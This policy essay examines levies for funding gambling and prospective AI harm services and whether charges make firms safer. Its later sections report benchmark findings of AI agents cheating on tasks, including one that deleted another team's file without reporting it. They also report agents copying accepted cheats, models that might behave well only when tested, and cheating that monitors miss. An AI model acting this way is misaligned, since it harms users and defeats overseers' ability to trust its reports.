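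The services still depend on ministers, and DCMS is responsible for both the gambling industry's interests and its regulation. The LabourList opinion piece *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026) accuses the department of caring more about the health of gambling companies than that of their customers. An AI levy would have the same problem if the ministry responsible for attracting AI investment chaired its board, so a health ministry would be a better choice.

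### The changeover

GambleAware was due to stop funding services on 31 March 2026, and the new commissioners were to take over the next day. Operators had paid the first year's levy by October 2025, so there was no shortage of money. But applications for prevention grants in England did not open until 14 January 2026, and OHID announced the first awards 13 days before the new funding year, according to Focus Gaming News' *Grants launched to help UK charities*.

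Thirteen days is too short for a charity to plan redundancies, let alone find another funder. Gordon Moody, a charity that treats about 250 people a year, had warned the previous October that it would soon have to turn people away because its core funding was ending (Newbury, 2025, *Gambling addiction charity in cuts crisis*). It is unclear how many people, if any, it turned away.

DCMS offered emergency grants for April to June 2026. According to DCMS's *Gambling Levy Transition Fund* (2026), a charity that had received £120,000 a year could get up to £30,000, normally after it had spent the money. Only charities that had applied for levy money and been awarded none could apply. A charity that lost £500,000 of donations and won a £20,000 levy grant would therefore have been ineligible. GambleAware spent £8.3 million in 2025/26 to keep the system stable while charities waited for decisions,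 according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Anna Hargrave, Chief Executive, GambleAware* (2026), which summarises GambleAware's closing letter to MPs.

In that letter, Hargrave warned that the new system had no overall leader or national strategy. NHS England had also rejected a proposal for a single clinical records system. Hargrave argued that staff could miss patients at high risk of suicide if regional and national services kept separate records. GambleAware had an obvious interest in defending the system it had built, but NHS England could check for this specific danger.

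### Who received the prevention money

OHID's *VCSE sector gambling harms prevention and resilience funding* (2026) lists provisional awards of £25.4 million over two years to 33 charities and community groups in England. GamCare (£4.0 million), the education charity YGAM (£3.0 million) and Betknowmore (£3.0 million) account for 39% of the total. OHID gave another £12 million to local councils for the first year. Applicants had to promise to take no money directly from the gambling industry after 1 April 2026, except from lotteries. They also had to review any materials and methods they had adopted while funded by the industry or GambleAware.

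LabourList complained that the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID) had rejected newer, independent charities on vague grounds while accepting older ones with healthy reserves from years of industry funding. The article did not name the rejected charities. A funder has good reasons to check whether an applicant can manage public money, but a test of financial strength favours organisations that the old system funded well. A new AI levy could have the same effect if it required three years of accounts, because the charities with the longest records in AI safety education may be those that technology companies have supported.

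OHID added seven organisations on 6 November 2026 (Tupikova, 2026, *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund*). One was Gambling with Lives, a charity set up by bereaved parents that has long criticised the industry. Total funding rose to £39.7 million for 40 organisations, including £3.06 million for Chapter One and £2.77 million for Waythrough (Evans, 2026, *OHID expands gambling-harm funding to £39.7 million across 40 organisations*). These awards are also provisional.

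Another addition was Gamban, which makes software that blocks gambling websites and apps. A partnership funded by GambleAware had given away more than 100,000 licences for the software since December 2020. Gamban said that OHID had excluded it from the first round because it is a limited company. *Gamban Free Again In England After OHID Funding* (Mullan, 2026) reported that Gamban charged new users in England £4.99 a month or £29.99 a year from the end of March, and that the software became free again only after the November award. People with existing licences kept them until they ran out. For seven months, new users who wanted to stop gambling had to pay for a tool that had been free, even though a levy to reduce gambling harm had already raised the money.

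### Treatment and reserves

NHS England left the national gambling helpline with GamCare to avoid a break in service. It had little choice, because GamCare owns the phone number, which operators, banks, councils and charities all publicise. NHS England's *National Gambling Helpline* (2026) explains that a change would have needed a long lead time and could have disrupted access for patients. A public body that funds an AI helpline should own the number and web address from the start, so that it can change the provider without losing callers.

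Other contracts were also temporary fixes. NHS England awarded one directly to the Hurley Group, a GP organisation, citing administrative and operational delays, according to a notice reproduced by Stotles, a procurement database. GamCare's treatment contracts last only one year. Regional health boards are due to take over commissioning from April 2027, so services in England face a second handover a year after the first. Scotland made at least one longer commitment, a grant to Glasgow of more than £3.44 million over three years, according to *Glasgow awarded levy grant to tackle gambling-related harms* (Evans, 2026). Wales did not open applications for its prevention grants for charities until 31 August 2026, five months into the new system, according to WCVA, the Welsh voluntary sector council.

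GamCare prepared by building up its reserves, which rose from £11 million to almost £16 million in 2025/26. Its industry donations fell from £7.5 million to £4.2 million that year, but it spent £14.8 million of its £19.9 million income. The reserves would cover about 13 months of spending, although £2.4 million is restricted to particular uses. Full-time-equivalent staff fell from 241 to 198, according to SBC News' *GamCare banks £16m buffer to protect frontline services under levy transition* (2026). GamCare said it held more cash because its funding was uncertain and paid in arrears. This was sensible for a charity in its position, but it left money meant for gamblers unspent because GamCare could not find out how much it would receive the next year.

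Small charities couldn't save on that scale. The Gambling Lived Experience Network, a charity for people who have suffered gambling harm, called it "needlessly reckless" to make existing services compete for their funding during the transition, according to SBC News (2026). It suggested holding their funding steady for a while instead. This would have reduced independence only a little, because the levy could have paid the old grants for another year without giving operators any say over them. Some materials that the industry had originally paid for would have stayed in use for longer. Most of the disruption came from late decisions, not from independence itself.

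### Are the services any better?

As of early December 2026, no outcome figures for the new system appear to have been published, although DCMS has promised annual reports on the levy's progress.

In the last year of the voluntary system, the average score of GamCare's patients on a standard scale of gambling problems, which runs from 0 to 27, fell from 14.4 at the start of treatment to 3.3 at the end. Almost 97% of those who completed treatment and answered a survey reported a positive change. Both figures leave out people who dropped out, and neither has a comparison group. People usually seek help when things are at their worst, so some would have improved anyway. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, found no evidence that the industry had influenced GamCare's services, even though about a fifth of its income that year came from industry donations.

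Patients may now trust the services more, which was one reason for changing the source of funding. The government could test this by asking people who had avoided treatment whether the old source had put them off and whether they knew it had changed.

Better research will also take years. UKRI plans to spend £20 million to £25 million a year on gambling research until 2030. Much of its early funding went to quick reviews of existing studies and to partnerships that plan future work. For example, Sheffield Addictions Research Group's *A Co-produced Research Partnership to Transform the UK Gambling Harm Support* (2026) describes a 12-month partnership at the University of Sheffield that will prepare a proposal for a four-year programme on treatment and recovery. If the proposal succeeds, the programme is unlikely to produce full results before 2031.

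The levy also hasn't ended arguments about bias. In 2025, GambleAware accused expert witnesses, including Heather Wardle, who leads UKRI's new evidence centre, of undermining important work, according to SBC News (2025). Operators may now argue that the money goes to their critics. Researchers can best answer this by publishing their methods before they see the results and by sharing their data, so that sceptics can check the work.

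### Britain's debt-advice levy

Britain's debt advice levy is an older model for separating payers from services. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates banks and lenders, collects the levy to pay for free debt advice. It passes the money to the Money and Pensions Service, a public body that commissions the advice in England. The governments in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland arrange their own. Lenders can comment on the cost but do not choose the advisers.

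This separation has lasted since 2012, first under a predecessor body, but it has not guaranteed continuity. When the Money and Pensions Service planned to replace its regional grants with new contracts, advice charities warned that face-to-face help would shrink. In early 2022 it dropped that part of the plan and extended the existing grants. NHS England might have extended gambling charities' existing grants in the same way.

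Debt advice also has looser rules on outside money. Creditors make voluntary payments to StepChange, a large debt charity, when it arranges for their customers to repay them. Creditors have a reason to support StepChange because some of these customers might otherwise pay nothing, but the payments could also give the charity a reason to favour repayment plans over debt write-offs. Regulation and professional standards limit this risk. For gambling, OHID chose a simpler rule and banned direct industry money. An AI levy should start with the same ban, because a crisis line has no repayments to collect and no similar reason to need direct payments from a chatbot company.

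### What AI researchers need besides money

Large technology companies already pay for a lot of AI research. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, examined AI academics at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding could be traced had received money from big technology firms. A levy could replace some of that money. If the £19 million levy in the earlier example followed Britain's split, £3.8 million a year would go to research, which is enough for several studies of chatbot users but very little by the industry's standards.

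Levy funding alone would not make researchers independent, because the companies also hold the usage records that researchers need. If a company can choose who sees those records, a researcher with a levy grant still has to stay on good terms with the company.

The outside academics who worked on Meta's study of the 2020 American election took no money from the company and had the final say over what the papers concluded. But Meta employees handled the raw data, and the academics depended on them to know what data existed. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as an independent observer, judged the research sound but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not think it should be a model for later projects. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues showed that Facebook had temporarily changed its news feed during one of the experiments, which made the results harder to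 interpret. Chatbot companies update their models so often that the same problem could arise in almost any long study.

The law can take that choice away from companies. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers studying serious risks in the EU can apply through a national regulator for data that the largest platforms and search engines do not publish. This right should extend to ChatGPT now that the European Commission has designated it, but it will not cover a companion app that falls outside the Act. In Britain, a 2025 law lets ministers create a similar right for services under the Online Safety Act, which leaves out some private chatbots. A levy law could close these gaps by requiring every company that pays the levy to give researchers access to its data.

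That duty should cover usage records, the dates of model updates and the results of the company's own safety tests. Conversations with chatbots can be private, so researchers should analyse them inside a secure public facility and take out only totals and averages. Studies of individual conversations should also require the users' consent.

Researchers also need to test the models. A study of how a chatbot responds to suicidal users may involve thousands of messages that break the company's terms of use, and the company could close the researcher's account. Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024) proposed a "safe harbor", under which companies would promise not to suspend or sue people who do such research in good faith. Protection in law would be stronger, because a company couldn't withdraw it after an embarrassing result. The law would have to exclude people who steal data or publish instructions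 for serious harm.

Every grant and data agreement should include a right to publish. The company could get 30 days to point out factual errors, private information or a security flaw it needs to fix, but it shouldn't be able to block the paper or edit the conclusions. If the company and the researcher disagreed about whether something was private, the regulator could decide.

Conflict-of-interest rules are harder to get right. AI companies often give researchers free use of their models, which can be worth more than a cash grant. A scientist who receives £200,000 of free tokens has as much to lose as one who receives a cheque for that amount. Levy grants should therefore cover the ordinary price of access. But banning everyone who has ever worked with a large AI company would exclude many of the people who best understand the technology. A more workable rule would bar grant holders from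 taking money, free computing or paid consulting from levy payers during the project and for a year before and after it, and would require them to disclose earlier ties. Reviewers of grant applications should follow the same rule.

### Services that buy from the companies

Crisis lines may use language models from companies that pay the levy to summarise calls or train counsellors, and child-protection hotlines may use them to sort reports. This is fine if the tools are good, but it can recreate the dependence that the levy was supposed to end. Suppose a company that pays the levy also gives a crisis line free software that saves it £300,000 a year. If the line publishes a report that damages the company, it could lose the software and have to cover the extra cost partway through the year.

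Services should pay for their tools and buy them through open competition. The contract should guarantee continued access for a fixed period, and the service should be able to move its records to another supplier. If a service counts which chatbots its callers mention, it should not rely solely on a model from one of those chatbots' makers to classify the calls. Staff could check a random sample by hand or run it through a rival's model.

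Levy-funded services should be barred from letting suppliers train AI models on callers' conversations, even in exchange for a discount. Millions of conversations with people in distress could be valuable training material for an AI developer. Crisis Text Line, an American charity that counsels people by text message, shared anonymised conversation data with Loris, a company it had founded to sell customer service software. It ended the arrangement in early 2022 after *Politico* reported on it.

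A service needs funding secure enough that it can publish unwelcome findings and keep its staff. Grants should last at least three years, and commissioners should announce renewals six months before the old grant ends. If they miss that date, the existing grant should continue at the same level. Payment in advance matters most for small charities. A helpline that employs 40 counsellors at £45,000 a year each spends £1.8 million a year on them. If the commissioner paid at the end of each quarter, the charity would need £450,000 of its own money to cover their wages until the first payment.

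## Whether a levy makes firms safer

A levy gives a company a reason to make its product safer only if doing so lowers the company's levy bill. Suppose a chatbot company could add a safeguard that recognises suicidal users and stops the chatbot from encouraging them. The safeguard would cost the company £2 million a year and save public services £6 million. The public would benefit, but whether the company gains depends on how the government calculates the levy.

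| Type of levy | What the company saves each year | Does the saving cover the £2m cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed percentage of revenue | £0 | No |
| Reset each year to match costs, company has 10% of the market | £0.6m | No |
| Reset each year to match costs, company has 40% of the market | £2.4m | Yes, with £0.4m left over |
| Half of each company's harm, all of it measured | £3m | Yes, with £1m left over |
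| Half of each company's harm, only half of it measured | £1.5m | No |

Under a levy set at a fixed percentage of revenue, careful and careless companies pay the same rate, as they did under Superfund's taxes on chemicals. If the levy is reset every year, the safeguard cuts the whole industry's bill by £6 million, but the company saves only its market share of that. Slower resets weaken the incentive further. If the levy is reset every three years, even the company with 40% of the market would spend £6 million on the safeguard before its levy fell.

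The last two rows use risk rating, which means charging each company according to its own measured risk or record of harm. The company's saving is £6 million, multiplied by the share of harm the government can measure and by the share of that measured harm it charges for. The safeguard pays for itself when the product of these two shares is more than a third. A government that could measure only half the harm might charge the full cost of that half, which would bring the saving back up to £3 million. But a company whose harm was easy to measure would then pay twice as much as one whose harm was equal but hard to measure.

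A company may add the safeguard anyway, to avoid lawsuits or bad publicity, or because its staff think it is right. The calculation shows only whether the levy gives it an extra reason to do so.

### Britain's soft drinks levy

Britain's Soft Drinks Industry Levy is good evidence that companies change their products when doing so reduces what they owe. Manufacturers and importers pay by the litre, at a rate that depends on the drink's sugar content. Drinks with less than 5 grams of sugar per 100 ml incur no levy. Since April 2026 the rate has been 20.8p a litre for drinks with at least 5 but less than 8 grams, and 27.8p for those with 8 grams or more, according to *Check if your drink is liable for the Soft Drinks Industry Levy*. A company that sells 10 million litres a year of a drink with 9 grams owes £2.78 million. Cutting the sugar to 6 grams would reduce that to £2.08 million, and cutting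 it to 4.9 grams would reduce it to nothing.

The government announced the levy in March 2016 but did not start it until April 2018, to give companies time to change their recipes. Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of the announcement and implementation*, analysed about 210,000 observations of drinks on supermarket websites between September 2015 and February 2019. They compared the results with what earlier trends predicted, and used exempt drinks (fruit juices and milk-based drinks) as a check. By February 2019 the share of non-exempt drinks with more than 5 grams of sugar was 33.8 percentage points lower than predicted. The exempt drinks showed little sign of any effect.

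Many drinks companies cut sugar before the levy began. *Labelling changes in response to a tax on sugar-sweetened beverages* found that, among the fizzy drinks it examined, the share with 5 grams of sugar or less per 100 ml rose from 16% in 2014 to 63% in 2018, and that many companies had announced new recipes during the two-year notice period. *The impact of the UK soft drink industry levy*, which followed one large supermarket's products, found that the share of drinks below the levy's threshold rose by another 8 percentage points when the levy began and kept rising gradually until at least March 2020.

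The soft drinks levy reduced how much sugar people bought, mostly because manufacturers put less sugar in their drinks. Brogaard and Vyas (2026), in *Assessing recent changes to the Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, report that it cut purchases by an average of 18 calories per person per day, and that nearly 80% of the fall came from new recipes. Official figures in Action on Sugar's *New statistics reveal significant sugar reduction* show that the total sugar sold in these drinks fell by 39.8% between 2015 and 2024, even though people bought 13.5% more of them by volume, so the average litre had about 47% less sugar.

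The levy may not have caused all of the change in soft drinks. *Reductions in sugar sales from soft drinks in the UK* notes that the government also asked food companies to cut sugar by 20% and ran a large public awareness campaign. But drinks that could be subject to the levy changed sharply while exempt drinks changed little, which is hard to explain without the levy.

The sugar bands also led companies to stop cutting sugar once their drinks were just below the 5-gram line. Before the levy, 2% of the soft drinks sold, by volume, had between 4.5 and 5 grams of sugar. Brogaard and Vyas found that the share is now about 8%, partly for this reason. Cutting a drink from 5.1 grams to 4.9 saves the whole charge, but cutting it from 4.9 to zero saves nothing more. From January 2028 the line will move to 4.5 grams and the levy will cover milk-based drinks. Brogaard and Vyas expect these two changes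 to cut purchases by only 0.3 calories a day. FoodIngredientsFirst reported that manufacturers that had already changed their recipes accused the government of changing the target. A charge on each gram of sugar would have avoided both the clustering below the line and the dispute over moving it, because every cut would have saved some money.

A levy raises less money when companies avoid it by improving their products. The Treasury first expected £520 million from the soft drinks levy in its first year and collected about £240 million. That was a success for public health, but a crisis line funded by the levy would have faced a shortfall like Superfund's.

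Sugar is also much easier to charge for than most AI harms. It directly causes the damage, the company controls how much it adds, and a laboratory test can check the label. Officials have no similar measure of how dangerous a chatbot is to a lonely user.

### Injury claims at work

If officials can't measure the danger in a product, they can charge companies for past harm instead. American employers already pay for workplace injuries in this way. Most must buy insurance that covers injured workers' medical bills and part of their lost wages, and insurers adjust the price according to each employer's past claims. This is experience rating. A simplified version of the formula is:

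Price multiplier = (1 − Z) + Z × (actual claims ÷ expected claims)

Z is the weight on the employer's own record. Insurers use a higher weight for large employers, because a small firm's record depends mostly on luck. If Z is 0.8 and a large employer halves its claims from the expected level, its multiplier falls from 1 to 0.6. On a premium of $1 million, it saves $400,000. If a small employer with a Z of 0.1 also halves its claims, its multiplier falls to 0.95. On a premium of $20,000, it saves $1,000, so it has almost no financial reason to buy a safer machine.

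A 2007 review by Emile Tompa and colleagues found moderate evidence that stronger experience rating reduced injuries. But many of the studies it reviewed had to rely on claims to measure injuries, and an employer can cut claims without preventing injuries. It can discourage workers from reporting injuries, dispute their claims, or bring them back on light duties before they have recovered. In a 2002 paper based on a survey of Quebec firms, Terry Thomason and Silvana Pozzebon found that experience rating was associated with both more effort on safety and more aggressive management of claims.

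GAO reported in 2009 that more than a third of the occupational health practitioners it surveyed said company officials or workers had asked them to give insufficient treatment in order to hide or play down an injury. The survey was about official injury records, not only insurance claims, but GAO listed fear of higher insurance costs among employers' reasons for not reporting injuries.

A chatbot company could hide evidence of harm more easily than a factory can, for example by removing the crisis line's number from its replies if referrals raised its levy. Officials would need to measure harm at the crisis line or hospital, whether or not a chatbot had referred the person. They should also charge a company more if it withholds its records, so that hiding harm costs more than reporting it.

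When a harm is rare, chance also affects the size of a company's bill. An app that averages four serious cases a year could have one case this year and seven the next. At £500,000 per case, the bill would rise from £500,000 to £3.5 million, although the app was no more dangerous. Averaging over several years would make the bill steadier, but by then the company might have replaced the model that did the harm.

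### Risk-based deposit insurance

Banks' deposit insurance premiums depend on signs of risk that regulators can see before a bank fails. An AI levy set in the same way would suit harms that are rare or slow to appear, provided that the signs are reliable.

Until 1993, American banks all paid the same rate for deposit insurance per dollar of deposits, however recklessly they lent. Savings institutions paid flat rates too, and when hundreds of them failed in the 1980s and early 1990s, taxpayers lost about $124 billion. Flat pricing was one of many causes, along with high interest rates and lax supervision. Congress then ordered regulators to charge riskier banks more.

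The rates differed little at first. They ran from 23 to 31 cents per $100 of deposits, so a bank with $1 billion of deposits could save at most $800,000 a year by moving from the riskiest group to the safest. From 1996 to 2006 the insurance fund held more than its target, and over 90% of banks paid nothing. These banks could take somewhat more risk and still owe nothing. An AI levy that stopped collecting whenever its reserve was full would have the same problem, even if its formula included risk.

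Armen Hovakimian, Edward Kane and Luc Laeven compared banks in 56 countries during the 1990s and found that deposit insurance did less to encourage risk-taking where it came with controls such as risk-based premiums and limits on coverage. Countries with those controls may also have had better supervisors, so the study is only modest evidence that the premiums themselves reduced risk-taking.

The signs of risk used to set a levy can also miss serious risks. Supervisors' ratings affect what American banks pay for deposit insurance, and supervisors rated Silicon Valley Bank satisfactory overall until August 2022. It failed in March 2023, after customers whose deposits were mostly above the insured limit tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day. The insurer protected these customers and those of another failed bank anyway, and billed mainly large banks for the estimated $16 billion cost. An AI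 regulator would have to set charges for products that may be only months old, without the decades of data on failures that bank regulators had.

### Fees set by expert forecasts

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that the government promise to cover AI disasters too large for any insurer. In return, every developer above a computing threshold would pay a fee each time it trained a model. A government agency would estimate how much damage each kind of disaster would do. No company has a claims record for disasters that have never happened, so the probabilities would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers.

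If a disaster would cost £100 billion and the experts put the chance at 1 in 10,000, the fee would be £10 million. If the experts halved their estimate because of a safeguard, the developer would save £5 million.

Trout wants to avoid repeating a mistake from the American nuclear programme. The government charged nuclear operators a fee for similar protection, set at a fixed rate per unit of each plant's maximum power output. An operator could lower its fee by building a smaller plant, but not by running a plant more carefully.

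Developers have a reason to tell the survey that their models are safe. Trout proposes scoring the answers with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which experts give their own view and predict what the others will say. An answer earns a bonus if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. For example, if the experts expect 10% of the group to put the risk above 1 in 1,000 and 25% do, those 25% get the bonus. People who sincerely hold a view tend to think that others underestimate how common it is, so an honest answer gives them the best chance of a bonus. The government could also ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee, and fine companies that agreed on their answers in advance.

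The method can encourage experts to say what they believe, but those beliefs may still be wrong. With no disasters to compare against, nobody would find out whether 1 in 10,000 was right. If next year's panel said 1 in 1,000, the £10 million fee would become £100 million. Trout also gives a sample question about how likely a disaster is for an AI trained with a certain amount of computing. A fee based on that answer alone would repeat the nuclear mistake, because a developer could reduce the fee only by training a smaller model. The survey would have to cover each developer's safeguards, and independent experts would need to know enough about them to answer.

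The fees would help pay for safety research, with the government topping up what developers gave to each project. Under the formula that Trout recommends, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project would get £16 million if four developers gave £1 million each, but only £4 million if one developer gave the whole £4 million. This favours research that many companies find useful, but a company that secretly split its £4 million among four partners would also get £16 million for its project. Trout acknowledges that both the survey method and the matching formula need more testing in practice.

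### Discounts for good test results

Other proposals would reward things that officials can check now. In *Gen Alpha can't write emails to grandma without ChatGPT*, May (2026), the founder of a digital wellness company, suggests taxing compulsive design features, such as endless chat, and giving deductions for features that protect children, such as alerts to parents. As with the sugar bands, a company could pay less by redesigning its product. But a feature is easier to verify than its effect, so a company could earn the deduction with an alert that parents never read.

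Faivre and Cen discuss cutting the tax for companies whose AI systems do well on standard tests of safety, fairness or privacy. Companies could choose how to improve their results. Faivre and Cen warn that companies might pass the tests while barely reducing the underlying risk, so officials would have to keep updating the tests and watching for gaming.

Current tests find large differences between models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. Among other things, the tracker measures how often AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the worst rate, at 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space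 deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

Differences that large could make a levy discount a real incentive. Suppose a company owes £10 million and can earn a discount of up to half, in proportion to its share of runs without cheating. With a cheating rate of 0.8% it would get £4.96 million off, and with a rate of 62.8% it would get £1.86 million off. The difference of £3.1 million a year would pay for the £2 million safeguard in the first example, if the safeguard reduced cheating that much.

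But the cheating score is a poor guide to what AI costs the public. When an agent deletes a file, the customer who chose to use the agent usually bears the loss, not a public service. Many incidents also cost little. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of 3,607 user-reported incidents from Reward Hacking in the Wild, classes 40.7% as causing no real damage and only 3.4% as severe. A single severe incident could cost more than all the harmless ones together.

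Gray Swan also scores models for sycophancy (flattery or excessive agreement) and "dark patterns" (manipulative design). Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for dark patterns; lower is better. These behaviours are closer to what might worry crisis line staff, but no published research appears to show that a chatbot with a lower score leads to fewer crisis calls. Before tying payments to the scores, a government could test this by comparing them with what a sample of callers later said about the chatbots they used.

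A model may also behave differently in use than in testing. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Labelling the cheat as rejected did little to stop other agents from copying it. A company could therefore earn a levy discount for a model that behaves well when tested alone but badly in a customer's team of agents.

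### Whether a score survives being worth money

A company that cares more about a test result than about what the test measures may improve only the result. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI company could do something similar without writing special code, by repeatedly training a model on tasks that looked like the test. The model could learn to behave well on those tasks and not elsewhere.

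Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to keep them out of training data. This helps, but a company could still commission similar tests and train on them. Officials would also have to catch subtler cheating as models learned to avoid the obvious kinds. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, and instead plants shortcuts whose use a program can detect. This reliably counts uses of the planted shortcuts but misses other cheating. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, uses an automated monitor and treats its cheating figures as minimums because the monitor may miss some cases. A levy discount based on detected cheating would reward a firm whose model hid its cheating as much as one whose model had stopped.

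A threshold would also create the soft drinks problem. If the discount required a score below 1%, GPT-6.2 Astra would qualify with 0.8%, while OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol would miss out with 1.1%. That difference might disappear if Gray Swan repeated the test.

Bad results are more trustworthy than good ones, because a company has no reason to fake them. A levy could therefore charge more for models with poor scores and stop rewarding improvements once a score was reasonably good. That would put pressure on the developer of the model at 62.8% without paying companies to compete over tenths of a percentage point. Officials should also change the tests every year and, without warning, test the version that customers use.

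### Paying for permission

A charge could make behaviour worse if people treat it as the price of permission. The best-known evidence is *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, who studied ten private nurseries in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six began fining parents 10 shekels, about $3 at the time, for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. Late pickups at those nurseries roughly doubled, and they stayed at that level after the fine was dropped 12 weeks after it began. The four nurseries without a fine saw no such change.

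Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, then stopped feeling guilty once they could pay for it. They could also judge from the fine how seriously the nursery took lateness, and it was less than 1% of the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. A much larger fine might have worked. The study shows that a small fine can backfire, but it covered only ten nurseries in one city, so it can't establish how often that happens.

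Later tests of the same idea have had mixed results. Tor Helge Holmås and colleagues found in 2010 that hospital patients in Norway stayed longer when local authorities faced fines for not taking them back into local care. But Michael Haselhuhn and colleagues found in 2012 that customers who had just paid a late fee at a video rental shop were less likely to return the next film late. Small charges can also have large effects. After England required large shops to charge 5p for a plastic bag in 2015, the main supermarkets' sales of those bags fell by more than 95%.

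Companies probably feel less guilt than parents, but the people who work for them may feel as much. A safety engineer who wants to delay a launch can argue that the product will hurt people. If the company pays a levy for each expected case, a manager can reply that the company has already covered the cost. Faivre and Cen call this risk a "moral license". The risk is greatest when a charge is tied to particular harms and set too low, so a risk-rated levy is more exposed to it than a levy set as a percentage of revenue.

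Faivre and Cen object to putting any price on some harms. If a company owed £500 for each person its software rejected because of race, it could compare what it owed with the cost of fixing the software. Even a well-calculated price would imply that some discrimination was acceptable. The same objection applies to privacy violations, and a payment can't undo the release of someone's medical records.

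A levy can pay for services that help these victims without becoming a fee for violating their rights. The law should say that paying the levy doesn't excuse a violation, and a company that discriminates should still face an order to stop, damages and a fine. A manager then can't fairly claim that the company has paid for permission to discriminate.

### Compared with lawsuits and rules

Liability can give a company a stronger reason to be careful than a levy does, because a company that causes £6 million of harm may have to pay for all of it. But it pays only when somebody can prove the claim. If claimants and public services recovered a tenth of the £6 million, the £2 million safeguard would save the company £600,000 in damages, the same amount it would save a company with 10% of the market under the cost-matching levy.

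Liability also fails when a company is too poor to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a start-up worth £50 million has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a £1 billion accident, and a £2 million safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent £5 million of expected harm a year. But the start-up can't lose more than its £50 million, so the safeguard would cut its own expected losses by only £250,000 a year, and it has little financial reason to buy it.

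Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages when a company's accident suggests that it also risked a larger one it couldn't have paid for. Trout objects that courts would have to guess how the smaller accident relates to the larger risk, and that companies might see good lawyers as a better investment than safety measures. Trout prefers compulsory insurance, partly because insurers can inspect a company and advise it, though they can't afford to monitor everything. Nuclear power operators set up their own inspection body, which once helped force out a power company's two top executives by sharing ignored warnings with the board and the regulator. Trout expects insurers and industry bodies to help regulators rather than replace them.

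A levy, like an insurance premium, is due before any accident, so it raises some money from companies that could never pay damages. But a start-up with a dangerous model and few customers would owe very little under a revenue levy. If the government instead charged the start-up £5 million a year for its expected harm, the start-up might have to close. That could be the right result, but a regulator could reach it more openly by refusing to let the start-up release the model.

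Regulators can set direct rules without calculating how much harm each company causes. If they know that the suicide safeguard works, they can require it, and companies with 10% and 40% of the market must both comply. Evidence from workplaces suggests that inspections make such rules effective. In 2012, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state had chosen at random for safety inspections with 409 similar uninspected ones. The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs, with no detectable loss of jobs. The random selection makes this stronger evidence than most studies of experience rating offer.

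| Tool | Reason to add the £2m safeguard | What somebody has to know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy on revenue | None | Each company's revenue | Careful and careless companies pay the same rate |
| Levy on half of measured harm | Saves £3m if officials measure it all | Harm from each company's products | Companies may hide harm |
| Liability | Saves £0.6m if claims recover a tenth of the harm | Which company caused a particular loss | Victims may lack proof, and companies may lack money |
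| Rule requiring the safeguard | A penalty for not having it | Which safeguards work | It may miss new dangers, and needs inspectors |

A safety rule gives a company no reason to do more than it requires, and a rule written for text chatbots may be useless once customers switch to voice. Officials may also require an expensive safeguard when a cheaper one would work as well, whereas a company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to look for the cheaper one.

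A government could base most of the levy on revenue, to keep the services' income steady, and divide a smaller part among companies according to measured harm. In the £19 million levy used earlier, that part might be 20%, or £3.8 million. A company responsible for a fifth of the industry's measured harm would owe £760,000 of it. If it halved its harm and its competitors changed nothing, its share would fall to a ninth and it would save about £340,000 a year. That saving might be enough to make the company remove messages that urge lonely users to come back, but it wouldn't cover the £2 million safeguard, which the government would have to require by law.
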